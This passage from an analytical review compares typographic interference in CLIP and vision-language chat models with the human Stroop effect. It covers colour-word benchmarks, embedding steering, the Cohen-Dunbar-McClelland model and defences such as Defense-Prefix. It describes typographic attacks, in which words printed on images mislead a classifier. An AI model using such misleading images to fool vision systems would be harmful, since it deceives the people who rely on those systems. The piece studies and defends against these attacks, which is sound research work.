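A further control shows why CLIP fails with real words. The researchers printed the invented word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of candidate colours. CLIP chose "zarp" for every image, whereas it had answered mostly with the ink colour for the scrambled words, when the list contained no matching string. In an ordinary colour-word test, the list always contains the written word, since the word is itself a colour. The zarp test used only ten distinct inks, but its result fits Materzyńska and colleagues' finding that CLIP can match pictures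 of nonsense strings to the same strings as typed text.

### Word and ink directions in the embedding

Teker and colleagues then looked for the source of the preference in CLIP's embeddings. For each written word and each ink colour, they collected the embeddings of images that shared it, kept the positions whose values varied least among those images, and averaged them. This gives an average vector μ for the concept. To *steer* an image from one concept to another, they subtracted the old average from its embedding E and added the new one:

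E′ = E − μ(old) + μ(new)

Steering succeeded if the edited embedding was closer to the caption for the new concept than to the caption for the old one:

Δ = s(E′, new caption) − s(E′, old caption) > 0

Changing the word worked for 100% of the pairs, with an average Δ of 0.0934. At CLIP's scale of 100, this gives odds of about 11,000 to 1 in favour of the new word. Changing the ink worked for 36.67% of the pairs, with an average Δ of −0.0017, which slightly favours the old colour. Rewording the ink captions raised the success rate to at most 41%, and making the edit larger didn't help.

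The edits also move the embedding by different distances. Swapping one word for another moved it 6.36 on average, compared with 2.99 for swapping one ink for another. These distances must refer to embeddings before CLIP rescales them to length 1, since averages of unit-length vectors can't be more than 2 apart. The ink vectors also point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.79, so subtracting one and adding another largely cancels out.

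There are two reasons to be careful with the ink result. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may miss colour information that is spread more widely through the embedding. CLIP's success with scrambled words supports this, because the embedding must hold usable information about those inks for CLIP to name them. The paper also describes the averaging in two ways. In the main text, the averages cover all images with a given ink, whatever the word, but in an appendix they cover only congruent images, in which word and ink always change together. The second procedure couldn't separate the effects of word and ink, so the first probably produced the different step lengths.

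The steering experiment also partly restates the behaviour it is meant to explain, since a model will usually follow the word if the word moves the embedding further than the ink colour does. The experiment measures this imbalance but does not explain how training produced it. A likely cause is captions that repeat the words in their images.

In pictures that look more like real scenes, CLIP didn't always favour the word. The researchers used the image generator FLUX.1 to make a small set of signs and icons with conflicting words and colours, then gave CLIP one caption for the writing and one for the dominant colour. The colour caption scored 0.83 for a green STOP sign, while the caption for the writing scored 0.99 for a red EXIT sign. A large area of colour can apparently outweigh a short word, but the set is too small to show how often this happens.

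### Chat models and an ambiguous question

Teker and colleagues showed the same 100 images to six open chat and captioning models and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour on the incongruent images. InstructBLIP gave it for 28.9% of them, and BLIP-2 named both colours for 31.1%, as in "The word BLUE is written in red". LLaVA 1.6 was the only one of these older models to give the ink colour more often than the word, at 54.4%.

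The question "What color is the word?" can refer to the ink or to the color the word names, so someone who sees BLUE in red ink might reasonably answer "blue". Teker and colleagues chose this wording deliberately, to imitate the ambiguity that they say people experience in the Stroop task, but then counted the ink as the correct answer. Their figures therefore show which reading a model defaults to, more than whether it can name the ink when the request is clear. Qwen2-VL, the most capable of the six models, named the ink between 24% and 97% of the time, depending on which of nine clearer wordings was used.

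The six models are also old. The earliest came out in 2022 and the latest, Qwen2-VL, in 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current chat models.

### Forty-seven models and two possible answers

Wang, Li and colleagues tested 47 chat models in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), including commercial models and open models with 1 to 110 billion parameters. Besides colour words, the benchmark contains photographs of objects with misleading labels, pictures with written descriptions that contradict a visual property, and tests without misleading words, such as naming the middle letter in a row. In the colour-word task, the models chose between two answers.

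The paper's headline result is an average accuracy of 0.852 on congruent items and 0.567 on incongruent ones. These averages cover every type of conflict except a set of harder "squared" tasks, so they are a poor guide to performance on colour words. The congruent average is also lower than every congruent score in the paper's breakdown by task, where the lowest is 0.859, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations. The paper gives the benchmark's size as 4,410 questions, but this equals the total for the three more realistic categories alone. Adding the colour-word and letter tasks would bring it to 7,142.

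The breakdown by task is more informative. The table gives average accuracy for the conflicts that involve writing.

| What the writing contradicts | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Ink colour | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Object, with one word laid over the picture | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Object, with a sentence laid over the picture | 97.7% | 82.5% |
| Object, with a sentence below the picture | 97.6% | 81.0% |
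| Object, with a sentence drawn on its surface | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| Property such as mood or style | 97.1% | 56.2% |
| Ink colour, "squared" version | 59.1% | 36.6% |

With ordinary colour words, the loss was under four points and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Misleading labels laid over objects caused losses of about 15 to 17 points. The largest losses came when the word contradicted a property that is partly a matter of judgement, such as "plain" written on a fancy cake.

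Text drawn on the object itself, such as "This is a truck" on the side of a car, barely lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues made those pictures with an image generator told to blend the text into the surface, so the writing may have been less prominent. The pictures were also harder, since accuracy was only 86% even when the text matched the object.

Wang and colleagues compared models' accuracy on questions about the text with their accuracy on questions about the object or ink colour it contradicted. With labelled objects, 35 of the 47 models scored more than 5 points higher on the text. Average accuracy was 82.0% for the text and 72.1% for the object. With colour words, 37 of the 43 models tested scored within 5 points on the word and the ink, and only four scored more than 5 points higher on the word.

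Those four models must have favoured the word by at least 44 points on average. The average gap across all 43 models was 8.4 points, and the 37 balanced models can account for only about half of that. An average loss on colour words can therefore hide the difference between a majority of models that rarely err and a few that mostly read the word.

The same group, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), found a clearer effect in an earlier study, *Machine Psychophysics*. They gave 108 models 84 images of colour words, half of them incongruent, again with two answer choices. Accuracy was significantly lower on the incongruent images. Some models guessed, some showed a conflict effect, and some, including GPT-4o, got nearly everything right. The larger set may have included more models that guessed or showed a conflict effect, and testing 108 models also makes a small average difference easier to detect.

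The "squared" version adds a second conflict. The model sees a coloured word and two options, which are also coloured words, and has to pick the option whose *meaning* matches the *ink* of the first word. For RED in blue ink, the answer is the option that reads BLUE, whatever its own ink. On incongruent items the models scored 36.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the conflict pulled them towards the wrong option. A model that nearly always names a single ink colour correctly can still fail when it has to match ink to meaning. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4o also remained vulnerable.

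### Lists of words

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan extended the basic task to longer lists in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of lists of one to forty words and asked the models either to read the words or to name the ink colours. The lists contained colour words that matched their ink, colour words that did not, a mixture of both, neutral office words or strings of the letter X.

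According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a release from PNAS Nexus, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly on mismatched lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports lower figures for long lists, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, which probably refer to the mismatched words in mixed lists.

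The controls make it hard to attribute the failures to losing track of forty items. The models named the ink colours of the X strings almost perfectly, so they could find and report colours in order. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy also stayed excellent on matching lists, and word reading was nearly perfect. The models failed when readable words contradicted the colours, and by Dolan's account they erred by going back to reading the text.

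Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing mechanism: a transformer can weigh the instruction against its tendency to read the word, but has no way to enforce the instruction. That may be right, but the figures also fit a simpler account. Once a chat model writes the printed word instead of the ink colour, its answer contains an example of reading, which makes the same error more likely on the next word. A longer list has more chances for a first error and more words after it that the error can affect. Mixed lists should be worst, as they were, because when a word matches its ink, the correct answer is the same for both tasks and doesn't show which one the model is doing.

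In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) showed 13 open models two colour words at a time and told them to name the inks, not read the words. When the second word contradicted its ink, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct ink a higher probability if the first word had also contradicted its ink than if it had matched. In InternVL 3.5 4B, the error rate on a mismatched second word was 2.5% after a mismatched first word and 17.5% after a matching one. Hu compares this to an effect in people, but also notes that a conflict may simply make clearer what the task requires.

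The largest models in Hu's test, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 and 72 billion parameters, named the inks correctly in every condition. But two words are far fewer than forty, and GPT-4o was also mostly right on short lists.

Hu also used a method related to sparse autoencoders to search for the part of InternVL 3.5 4B's language model that handles the conflict. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when both words contradicted their ink colours. Switching this group off raised the error rate on mismatched second words from 2.5% to 20.8% when the first word was also mismatched, and from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched its ink. Errors on matching second words hardly changed.

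This could mean that the features resolve conflicts, or that they help the model follow instructions in general. A model that had lost the instruction and just read the words would still answer correctly whenever word and ink agree. Hu found that the features were active in many unrelated contexts, which favours the second explanation. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a random group of features of the same size.

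Patel and colleagues repeated the list test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 and got similar results, but their main figures come from two models released in 2024, and TechRadar reported that readers criticised the study for this. Patel told Dolan that models which run code tend to solve the task perfectly, which he regards as avoiding the test. Running code does defeat the purpose of a test of attention, but a program that reads the pixel values is a sensible way to get the right colour if that is all someone wants. Patel also said, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and expects more training data would probably let them handle longer lists.

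### Rare colour names and questions inside the picture

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Color Is the Text?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and ran the commercial ones in April and May 2026. Each image contains one coloured word, drawn from 59 colour names such as "bronze", "denim" and "puce". In the standard version, the user types the question "What color is the text?" In the embedded version, the question appears in black letters inside the picture, and the user types only a request to answer it.

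The table gives the share of answers that named the written colour, for word–ink pairs that are relatively similar in colour.

| Model | Question typed | Question in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 34.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 78.5% |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 11.0% | 83.5% |

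Every model named the written colour more often when the question was in the picture. This may be because a model that has to read the question in the image is more likely to use the other writing there too. A model could also take "the text" to mean the question itself, but this can't explain the increase, because the question was black and the answer "black" counts as a different kind of error.

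Accuracy was only 1.5% to 11.5% across both versions, mostly because of vocabulary. A model that sees denim-coloured letters and answers "blue" is marked wrong. When Zhao and colleagues showed models plain patches in 11 basic colours, Qwen3-VL-8B named 100% correctly and Gemma 3 4B 91%, compared with 8.5% and 11.9% for the 59 colours. The share of answers that repeat the written word is therefore a better measure, though it may include some defensible answers when the written colour is close to the ink colour.

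Zhao and colleagues dealt with both problems by grouping the 59 colours into 11 families and keeping only the images whose word and ink belong to different families. For the embedded questions, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 38.4%, and the share of word answers was 21.6%. Before the regrouping, that share was 19.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the average of about 50% for the fifteen models in their main table. The two figures evidently cover different sets of answers. The embedded question clearly makes models read the word more often, but how much more often for common colours is uncertain.

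### Why the results disagree

How strongly a model follows colour words depends heavily on what else the test asks of it, as GPT-4o's results in three of the designs show. It got nearly everything right with one common colour word and two possible answers. With one rare colour word and an open answer, it gave the written word 12.5% of the time, and 47% when the question was inside the picture. With mismatched lists, its accuracy on the ink colour ranged from 91% to 15%. Its developer may have updated the model between these tests, but no plausible update would produce differences this large.

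List length probably has the largest effect among recent models, since GPT-4o's score fell 76 points between lists of five and forty words. The question's wording matters most when it leaves the task unclear. Teker and colleagues' question could be answered with either the word or the ink colour, while Hu told models not to read the words. Wording can't fully explain the failures on long lists, because the models named the inks correctly at the start of those lists.

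The effect of the answer format is harder to judge. Two fixed options rule out answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red", which an open question allows, and a model could score 50% by guessing. The 93% in Wang and colleagues' test is far above that, so their models must have recognised most of the ink colours. But including the ink colour in the options may have helped them by narrowing the colours to consider. A list of options hurts CLIP, because the list includes the written word, which matches the letters in the picture.

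Model generation explains some of the remaining differences. LLaVA 1.6 and the older models in Teker and colleagues' test often followed a single common colour word, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL models never did, even with two words. Newer models don't clearly do better on harder versions of the task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still failed on long lists, and GPT-5.2 gave the written word slightly more often than GPT-4o when the question was typed.

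The difference between CLIP and recent chat models probably also reflects how they use the image. Misleading words lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 80 points on ink colours, but lowered classifiers' accuracy by only 26 points on average on SCAM's objects. Wang and colleagues' chat models instead lost more on labelled objects (about 16 points) than on ink colours (4 points). CLIP's single embedding represents the word more strongly than the ink, whereas a chat model can use the patch vectors, from which naming a basic colour is easier than recognising an object.

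None of these tests includes a model newer than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, and none varies list length while asking for only one answer. A researcher could show an image of forty words and ask for the ink colour of only the seventeenth. If the model named the colour correctly, the collapse on long lists would come from writing out the whole answer. If it gave the printed word instead, the other words in the image would be making the ink colour harder to report.

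## Comparison with automatic reading in people

People in the Stroop task rarely name the wrong colour. They read the word but suppress it, which slows their response. A model that answers "red" when shown the word RED in blue ink has made the mistake that people usually avoid, so it is worth checking how much the two effects have in common before giving them the same name.

### Why people can't ignore the word

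Contradicting words slow people's colour naming, but contradicting ink barely slows their reading. Stroop had 70 students read 100 colour words aloud. They took 41.0 seconds when the words were in black and 43.3 when the ink contradicted them, a difference too small to be reliable. He then had 100 students name colours. They took 63.3 seconds for coloured squares and 110.3 for the ink of contradicting words, an increase of 74%. *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) reports a repeat of both experiments with nearly the same results.

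Reading speed alone doesn't explain why words interfere with naming colours. People read a word faster than they name a colour, but if that caused the interference, showing the colour early enough should make it interfere with reading instead. Glaser and Glaser (1982) showed the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and it still did not slow reading.

Stroop himself attributed the effect to practice. People are well trained to respond to a printed word in one way, by reading it, but they respond to a colour in several ways, such as naming it, admiring it or reaching for it. To test this, he had 32 students practise for eight days naming the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. Their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. Reading such words then took them 34.8 seconds, up from 19.4 before the practice, so the ink colour now interfered with reading. A day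 later, reading took 22.0 seconds, so the interference had mostly disappeared.

MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) produced a more lasting reversal. They taught people to call four arbitrary shapes "green", "pink", "orange" and "blue", and then showed the shapes in contradicting colours. After one day of training, the colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape's name did not interfere with naming the colour. After five days each interfered with the other, and after 20 days only the shape's name interfered. Yet people never became faster at naming the shapes than the colours, which is further evidence against the race explanation. The experiment also shows that "automatic" is a matter of degree. Colour naming gives way to reading, but it behaved like the automatic skill when people had practised naming the shapes for only a day.

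Even well-practised reading needs some attention. The Psychonomic Society's *When red is so red you don't mind the blue* describes how Serje Robidoux and Derek Besner eliminated the interference from colour words. They asked people to name the main colour of a patch that also contained bits of another colour, in places that changed from trial to trial, so that the task took all of their spatial attention. A colour word above the patch then made no difference, whether or not it matched the main colour. When a plain coloured frame replaced the patch, the interference came back. However, the word was separate from the colour being named, whereas nobody can look at the ink of a word without looking at the word. The finding therefore applies more directly to a note beside an apple than to coloured lettering.

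People are also slower to name a drawing when a contradicting word is written on it, while a contradicting drawing has little effect on reading the word. "Ankle" on a picture of a hand slows naming more than an unrelated word does, and nonsense strings slow it less than real words. But "cheese" on a picture of a mouse slows naming no more than an unrelated word, so the extra delay seems to depend on the word and picture belonging to the same category, rather than merely being associated. Bilingual people naming colours in one language are also slowed by words in their other language, typically about 75% as much as by words in the same one.

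### A network with two pathways

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small neural network that reproduces much of this. It has one pathway for ink colours and one for words, each running from input units through intermediate units to the same two outputs, "red" and "green". Two more units represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word".

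Each unit adds up the signals it receives, and the total n builds up gradually:

n(t) = τ · Σᵢ aᵢ(t) · wᵢ + (1 − τ) · n(t − 1)

Here aᵢ is the activation of a unit that feeds into it, wᵢ is the strength of the connection, and τ sets how fast the total changes. An S-shaped function then turns the total into an activation between 0 and 1:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t)))

The researchers trained the network by backpropagation, which adjusts the connections step by step to reduce errors and is also used to train today's large models. The training examples included words about ten times as often as colours and never combined the two. The extra practice with words made the word pathway stronger. The connection from a word to its intermediate unit reached 2.63, compared with 2.20 for a colour, and the word pathway's connections to the outputs were also stronger.

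The network represents attention through a negative bias of about −4 on every intermediate unit, which the instruction unit for a task cancels in that task's pathway. When the network has to name the ink colour of RED printed in green, the colour unit has no remaining bias and reaches an activation of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.20)), or 0.90. The word unit keeps its bias, so its total input is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and its activation is 0.20. That is too weak to decide the answer, but it raises the "red" output and lowers the "green" one. The network answers once one output has stayed far enough ahead for long enough, so this interference slows it down. When the task is reading, the colour unit's activation is only 0.14 and its connections to the outputs are weaker, so it has little effect.

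The curve's shape also explains why contradicting words hinder more than agreeing words help. In people, contradicting words usually slow responses by about 100 milliseconds, and agreeing words speed them up by 20 to 50. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct output has a total of 1.5, which gives an activation of 0.82. Because the curve flattens towards the top, an agreeing word that adds 1 to the total raises the activation only to 0.92, while a contradicting word that subtracts 1 lowers it to 0.62.

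MacLeod considered the model the most promising account available, though with a flaw. If the word appears well before the colour, interference in the network stays massive however long the gap, whereas in people it fades. Cohen and colleagues also set the instruction signals by hand and adjusted the strength of the filtering for each experiment. With only two words and two colours, the network contains no meanings, so it can't explain why "ankle" disturbs people who are naming a picture of a hand.

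### Which side gives way

CLIP shows the human asymmetry in an exaggerated form, since it nearly always gets the word right and usually gets the contradicting ink wrong. But the conflict leads to wrong answers in CLIP and mainly to slower responses in people. In Stroop's colour-naming test, 59% of the students left an average of 2.6 errors uncorrected in 200 responses. They probably made more errors than that, because they had been told to correct themselves, which CLIP has no opportunity to do.

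The asymmetry is much weaker in chat models shown a single word. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 47 models, a conflicting ink color lowered accuracy at reading the word by 1.5 percentage points, and a conflicting word lowered accuracy at naming the ink color by 3.7. Neither loss was statistically significant. Scores were near 95%, which left little room for a difference, and measuring how strongly each model preferred its answer might reveal one.

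### Whether meaning matters

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, tested whether a word misleads CLIP more when its meaning is close to the picture's. They wrote each of 150 words on each of 274 photographs, in red with a white border. Twelve of the words named broad categories such as "animal", and 138 named more specific ones. CLIP classified each photograph by choosing among the broad categories or among the specific ones. The table shows how often the word changed CLIP's answer.

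| Word on the photograph | Choosing a broad category | Choosing a specific category |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific | 28.3% | 74.0% |

The word disrupted CLIP most when it was one of the possible answers. In people, too, a word that could be a correct response on another trial interferes more than one that couldn't. CLIP's answer also changed fairly often when the word was not a possible answer, and some of the new labels were related to it in meaning. Other changes may have happened because the letters covered the middle of the picture.

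The researchers next measured how similar each written word was in meaning to the label CLIP had given the clean photograph. They used Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them in text. If CLIP worked like people, the words that changed its answer should have been closer in meaning to the original label than the words that didn't. The two groups were almost equally close, in all four conditions and for six different image encoders. Similarity in spelling made no difference either.

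In another test, Lemesle and colleagues compared the embeddings of 156 photographs with each other, first without any added text and then with the same word on every one. The word made all the photographs more alike. But photographs from the same category still formed clusters, and the pattern was much the same whether the word was "animal" or "person". They conclude that CLIP's image encoder does not represent written words and pictured things in a shared way, and that this sets it apart from people.

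That conclusion is stronger than the tests support. Word2Vec would probably count "cheese" and "mouse" as related because they occur in similar sentences, but this kind of relation doesn't add interference in people either. Comparing words from the same category with words from different categories would have been closer to the human experiments. Most pairs among the 138 specific words are also unrelated, so an effect limited to closely related words could easily disappear in the averages.

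Larger tests since then suggest the opposite. Wang, Zhao and Larson's pasted words misled CLIP more effectively when they were close to the photograph in its embedding space. The direction for a written name also overlaps slightly with the direction for its object, though an overlap that small would be hard to see in a grid of similarities between photographs. So CLIP's errors probably do depend somewhat on meaning, but unrelated words mislead it so easily that relatedness can add less.

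### Help from words that agree

Agreeing words help people less than contradicting words hurt them, and there is little good evidence on whether the same is true of models. Fort's stickers with the correct label brought CLIP to 100% accuracy on small photographs, so agreeing words do help, but accuracy can't go any higher, so the result may understate the benefit. The benchmark of 47 chat models compares agreeing words with contradicting ones and has no neutral words for most tasks, so its congruency effect combines help and harm. MacLeod makes the same criticism of many experiments on people.

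Even if a conflicting word clearly hurt a model more than a matching word helped it, that would be weak evidence of a human-like process. CLIP turns similarities into probabilities with a curve of the same shape as the one in Cohen and colleagues' network. If the right caption's similarity is 0.01 higher than its only rival's, its probability is 73%. A word that adds 0.02 to this lead raises the probability to 95%, and a word that subtracts 0.02 lowers it to 27%. The loss is about twice the gain, although the lead changes by the same amount in both cases. Any system that ends in such a curve will produce this pattern if it is mostly right without the word.

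### Following instructions

People can switch from reading words to naming their colours when asked, and a mismatch between word and colour interferes mainly with colour naming. CLIP has no equivalent of the instruction units. Its image encoder computes the same embedding whatever the captions say, so a caption can change which parts of the embedding matter but can't reduce the word's influence while the encoder is computing it.

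Lemesle and colleagues measured how caption wording changes the influence of the written word. With specific words and specific labels, the written word changed 74% of the answers when the caption was "a photo of a …". Captions aimed at the picture, such as "a red word label over a picture of a …", lowered this to between 63% and 70%, and captions aimed at the word raised it to between 78% and 88%. With the most effective caption, which also named the written word, the word still changed 35% of the answers.

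A chat model processes the question together with the image, so its instructions could work more like the signals in Cohen and colleagues' network. In most recent models, instructions work for a single word but fail on long lists, where GPT-4o began by naming ink colours and ended up mostly reading the words. Stroop's students worked through 100 items in a row without a comparable collapse.

### Reading two texts at once

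*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) tested people and models on a set of 300 images in which two letters share each position, one in thin sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one image the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people, each of whom saw a fifth of the images, read both texts completely in 96.0% of them.

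In most tests, six commercial models, two each from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, read the outlines about as well as people did. None of them got the shaded text right in more than 1% of the images, even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and told the model to ignore the outlines and focus on the shading. With that prompt, the Gemini models usually returned two texts, but the second was nearly always wrong. It sometimes contained a few correct letters and guesses for the rest.

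When the researchers shrank the images from 512 pixels across to 64, the sharp outlines vanished for people and models alike. The models then read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of the images, compared with 98.7% for people. So the sharp text had kept the models from reading the shaded text.

The six models seem to favour fine detail over broad shape, while people often do the opposite. When people see a large letter made up of small ones, they can usually name the large letter without trouble from the small ones, but the large letter interferes when they name the small ones.

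The study provides limited evidence about automatic reading. Both layers are text, so a model that reads only one hasn't preferred words to pictures. The people had unlimited time and could squint or move back from the screen, which removes the outlines much as shrinking the image does, while the models got a single image at a fixed size. The comparison would be fairer if the models could shrink the image and view it again, and they might then read both texts. The study does show that an instruction can't recover a signal that the model has already lost or never separated out, which is a different failure from being unable to hold back a word.

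### Whether size can stand in for time

People need time to overcome a contradicting word. Psychologists measure this time with the *forced-response method*, in which participants must answer at a signal while researchers vary how long the item has been visible. With less than about 200 milliseconds, people guess. With a little more, they do worse than chance on contradicting items because they have processed the misleading part but not yet corrected for it. After about 400 milliseconds, the effect shrinks.

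Wang and colleagues argue that a chat model's size is analogous to this processing time. In ordinary conflict tasks, small models lost accuracy on contradicting items, while large ones lost very little. In the harder "squared" tasks, which contain two conflicts, small models guessed on all items. Larger ones did well when everything agreed but fell below chance otherwise. The researchers interpret this as the equivalent of the human dip, with a large model on a hard task resembling a person given too little time on an easy one.

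The dip is evidence that the larger models take in the misleading information, but a simple shortcut would produce the same scores. A model that ignored ink and picked the option with the same word as the first item would be right whenever word and ink agreed and wrong whenever they didn't. Falling below chance rules out shortcuts that make accuracy rise steadily with model size, but not this one, so Wang and colleagues' claim that it rules out shortcuts is too broad.

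The larger problem is that the human curve follows the same people given more or less time, while each point on the model curve is a different model. A 70-billion-parameter model usually has different training data from a 7-billion-parameter one, often a different image encoder, and more training in following instructions. The comparison is closer to testing children of different ages, which would also show a changing Stroop effect but wouldn't reveal how long any one child needs. Larger models don't always do better, as the Gemma 3 models' results on handwritten notes showed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the largest models never fully recover on the hard tasks, whereas people do when they have enough time.

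Varying the computation within one model, for example by limiting how much a chat model may write before it answers, would be more convincing. The closest thing to time in CLIP is the sequence of layers, where the object becomes recognisable before the written word does, the reverse of the human order. People who have to answer too soon give the word and would do better with more time, whereas CLIP has good information about the object until the word interferes with it in later layers.

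### A shared cause or a shared symptom

The argument that this effect has the same cause in people and models rests on training. Stroop attributed it to unequal practice, MacLeod and Dunbar reversed it in a shape-naming experiment by changing the practice, and Cohen and colleagues reproduced it in a network whose main built-in imbalance was that it had been trained on more words than colours. Apple's researchers similarly changed CLIP's training data by removing images that contained text, after which misleading words did almost no harm. Few other studies of models come as close to MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment.

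The amount of practice can't be the whole explanation, though. Most caption words in LAION-2B don't appear in the image, so CLIP gets more practice at matching pictures of things than at reading. But reading practice is more consistent. Cohen and colleagues note that a string of letters nearly always goes with the same word, while red can also stand for heat, embarrassment or "stop", and that consistent practice strengthens a pathway more. For CLIP, the slogan on a tote bag is a similarly consistent clue to the caption. Stroop had a similar idea, that a word has one response and a colour has many.

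The parallel is weaker in how the effect develops. In people, interference peaks around the second or third year of school, as they learn to read, and then declines through most of adult life. Training CLIP-style models for longer improves their reading and can make them easier to mislead, with no sign of a later decline.

Stroop interference in people and typographic errors in models may have different causes. A person doing the Stroop task knows the right answer and must hold back another. CLIP suppresses no competing answer when it classifies an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. It is applying what it learned in training to a task its designers set later. People don't mistake the apple for an iPod, however long they have been reading. Chat models can easily name one ink colour but lose track of the task in a list, which suggests difficulty keeping to an instruction rather than an especially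 strong habit of reading.

Both cases can be right, because they concern different parts of the process. Training explains how the written word became strong, in people and in CLIP. What happens next depends on whether anything weakens the word's influence when the task calls for something else. With both instruction units off, Cohen and colleagues' network would have no such signal. The word's unit would reach 0.20 and the colour's 0.14, and the word would also have the stronger connections to the outputs, so the network would read the word whatever the question was.

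## Suppressing written words with prompts and learned prefixes

The simplest way to keep a model from following a word written in a picture is to change the accompanying text. This doesn't require retraining the model, but how well it can work depends on where the model combines the text with the picture.

### What a better caption can do for CLIP

CLIP compares the text with the image only at the last step, so rewording a caption changes the caption's embedding but not the image's.

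That can still be enough. In the earlier example with invented two-number embeddings, the apple caption was (0.6, −0.8), the iPod caption was (−0.6, 0.8), and CLIP classified the labelled apple, at (1, 1.5), as an iPod. If a better wording changes the captions to (0.98, −0.2) and (−0.98, 0.2), they depend mostly on the first number, which describes the object. The photograph's similarity is then 0.38 to the apple caption and −0.38 to the iPod caption, so CLIP answers "apple". The word is still in the image embedding, but the new captions give it little weight.

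Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, tested CLIP on 500 ImageNet photographs that had a wrong category name printed on them. CLIP was often misled when given two captions, "an image of" the object and "an image of" the written category. Adding two captions that mentioned the writing, such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it, improved accuracy by 30% for a base-sized CLIP and 58% for a large one.

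The added captions name the written word, so whoever writes them must already know that word. A text-recognition program could read it, but the same program could also cover the note.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder is not at fault. Part of their evidence is heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a caption's score. When the caption changed, the highlighted region moved from the word "dog" to the cat's face. But the encoder's activations were the same for both captions, and only the caption used to weight them differed. The maps are evidence that the embedding retains information about both the cat and the word, but not that a caption can redirect the encoder.

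### A learned word in front of the label

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) trains a prefix instead of searching for a better wording by hand. CLIP's text encoder looks up each word, or part of a word, in a fixed vocabulary that stores a list of numbers for it. Defense-Prefix adds one new entry and places it directly before the category name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [new token] dog". Every candidate label gets the same token, including the one that matches the misleading word. An image of a dog with a "mouse" tag should still resemble "a photo of a mouse", but not "a photo of a [new token] mouse".

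The numbers in the new entry start out random, and training changes nothing else in either encoder. The training images came from ImageNet-100, each in a clean version and one with a wrong category name added in a random font, size, colour and position. Two penalties adjust the token. The *defence loss* uses the image with the misleading word and the prefixed captions:

L(defence) = −log p(correct label)

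It shrinks as the prefixed captions give the correct label more probability. A token trained on this alone could distort what the category names mean, so the *identity loss* compares two sets of probabilities for the clean image:

L(identity) = Σₖ pₖ · log( pₖ / qₖ )

Here pₖ is the probability of label k with the ordinary captions and qₖ its probability with the prefixed ones. The loss is zero when the prefix leaves every probability unchanged. The token is trained to minimise

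L = L(defence) + 3 · L(identity)

Suppose CLIP gives a clean photograph 90% "dog" and 10% "wolf", and the prefix changes this to 60% and 40%. The identity loss is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, which adds 0.68 to the total loss after multiplying by its weight of 3. The defence loss is about the same size when the correct label gets about half the probability on an attacked image.

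With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the prefix raised average accuracy from 34.6% to 44.2% on ten datasets with computer-added words and from 46.8% to 64.5% on three collections of real notes. Average accuracy on the ten clean datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. The forgetting matrix of Materzyńska and colleagues did almost as well on the real notes but lowered accuracy on the clean datasets far more.

The average for real notes overstates the prefix's benefit because it weights collections of 171, 110 and 1,000 photographs equally. On the largest, RTA-100, which Azuma and Matsui created for this study, accuracy rose by 10.8 points, from 47.2% to 58.0%. The average loss on clean images was small, but accuracy fell by about 4 points on textures and 2.5 on flowers, and rose slightly on ImageNet.

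Without the identity loss, clean accuracy averaged 55.4%, so that loss is needed. A prefix trained only on clean images, with no defence loss, still raised accuracy on the real notes by 4 points, so a gain of that size may be noise. Accuracy on the real notes was 64.5% with the token before the category name and 55.7% with it at the end of the caption. Adding more tokens made results worse, and with three, accuracy on clean images dropped to 47.3%.

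### Moving the prefix to object detection

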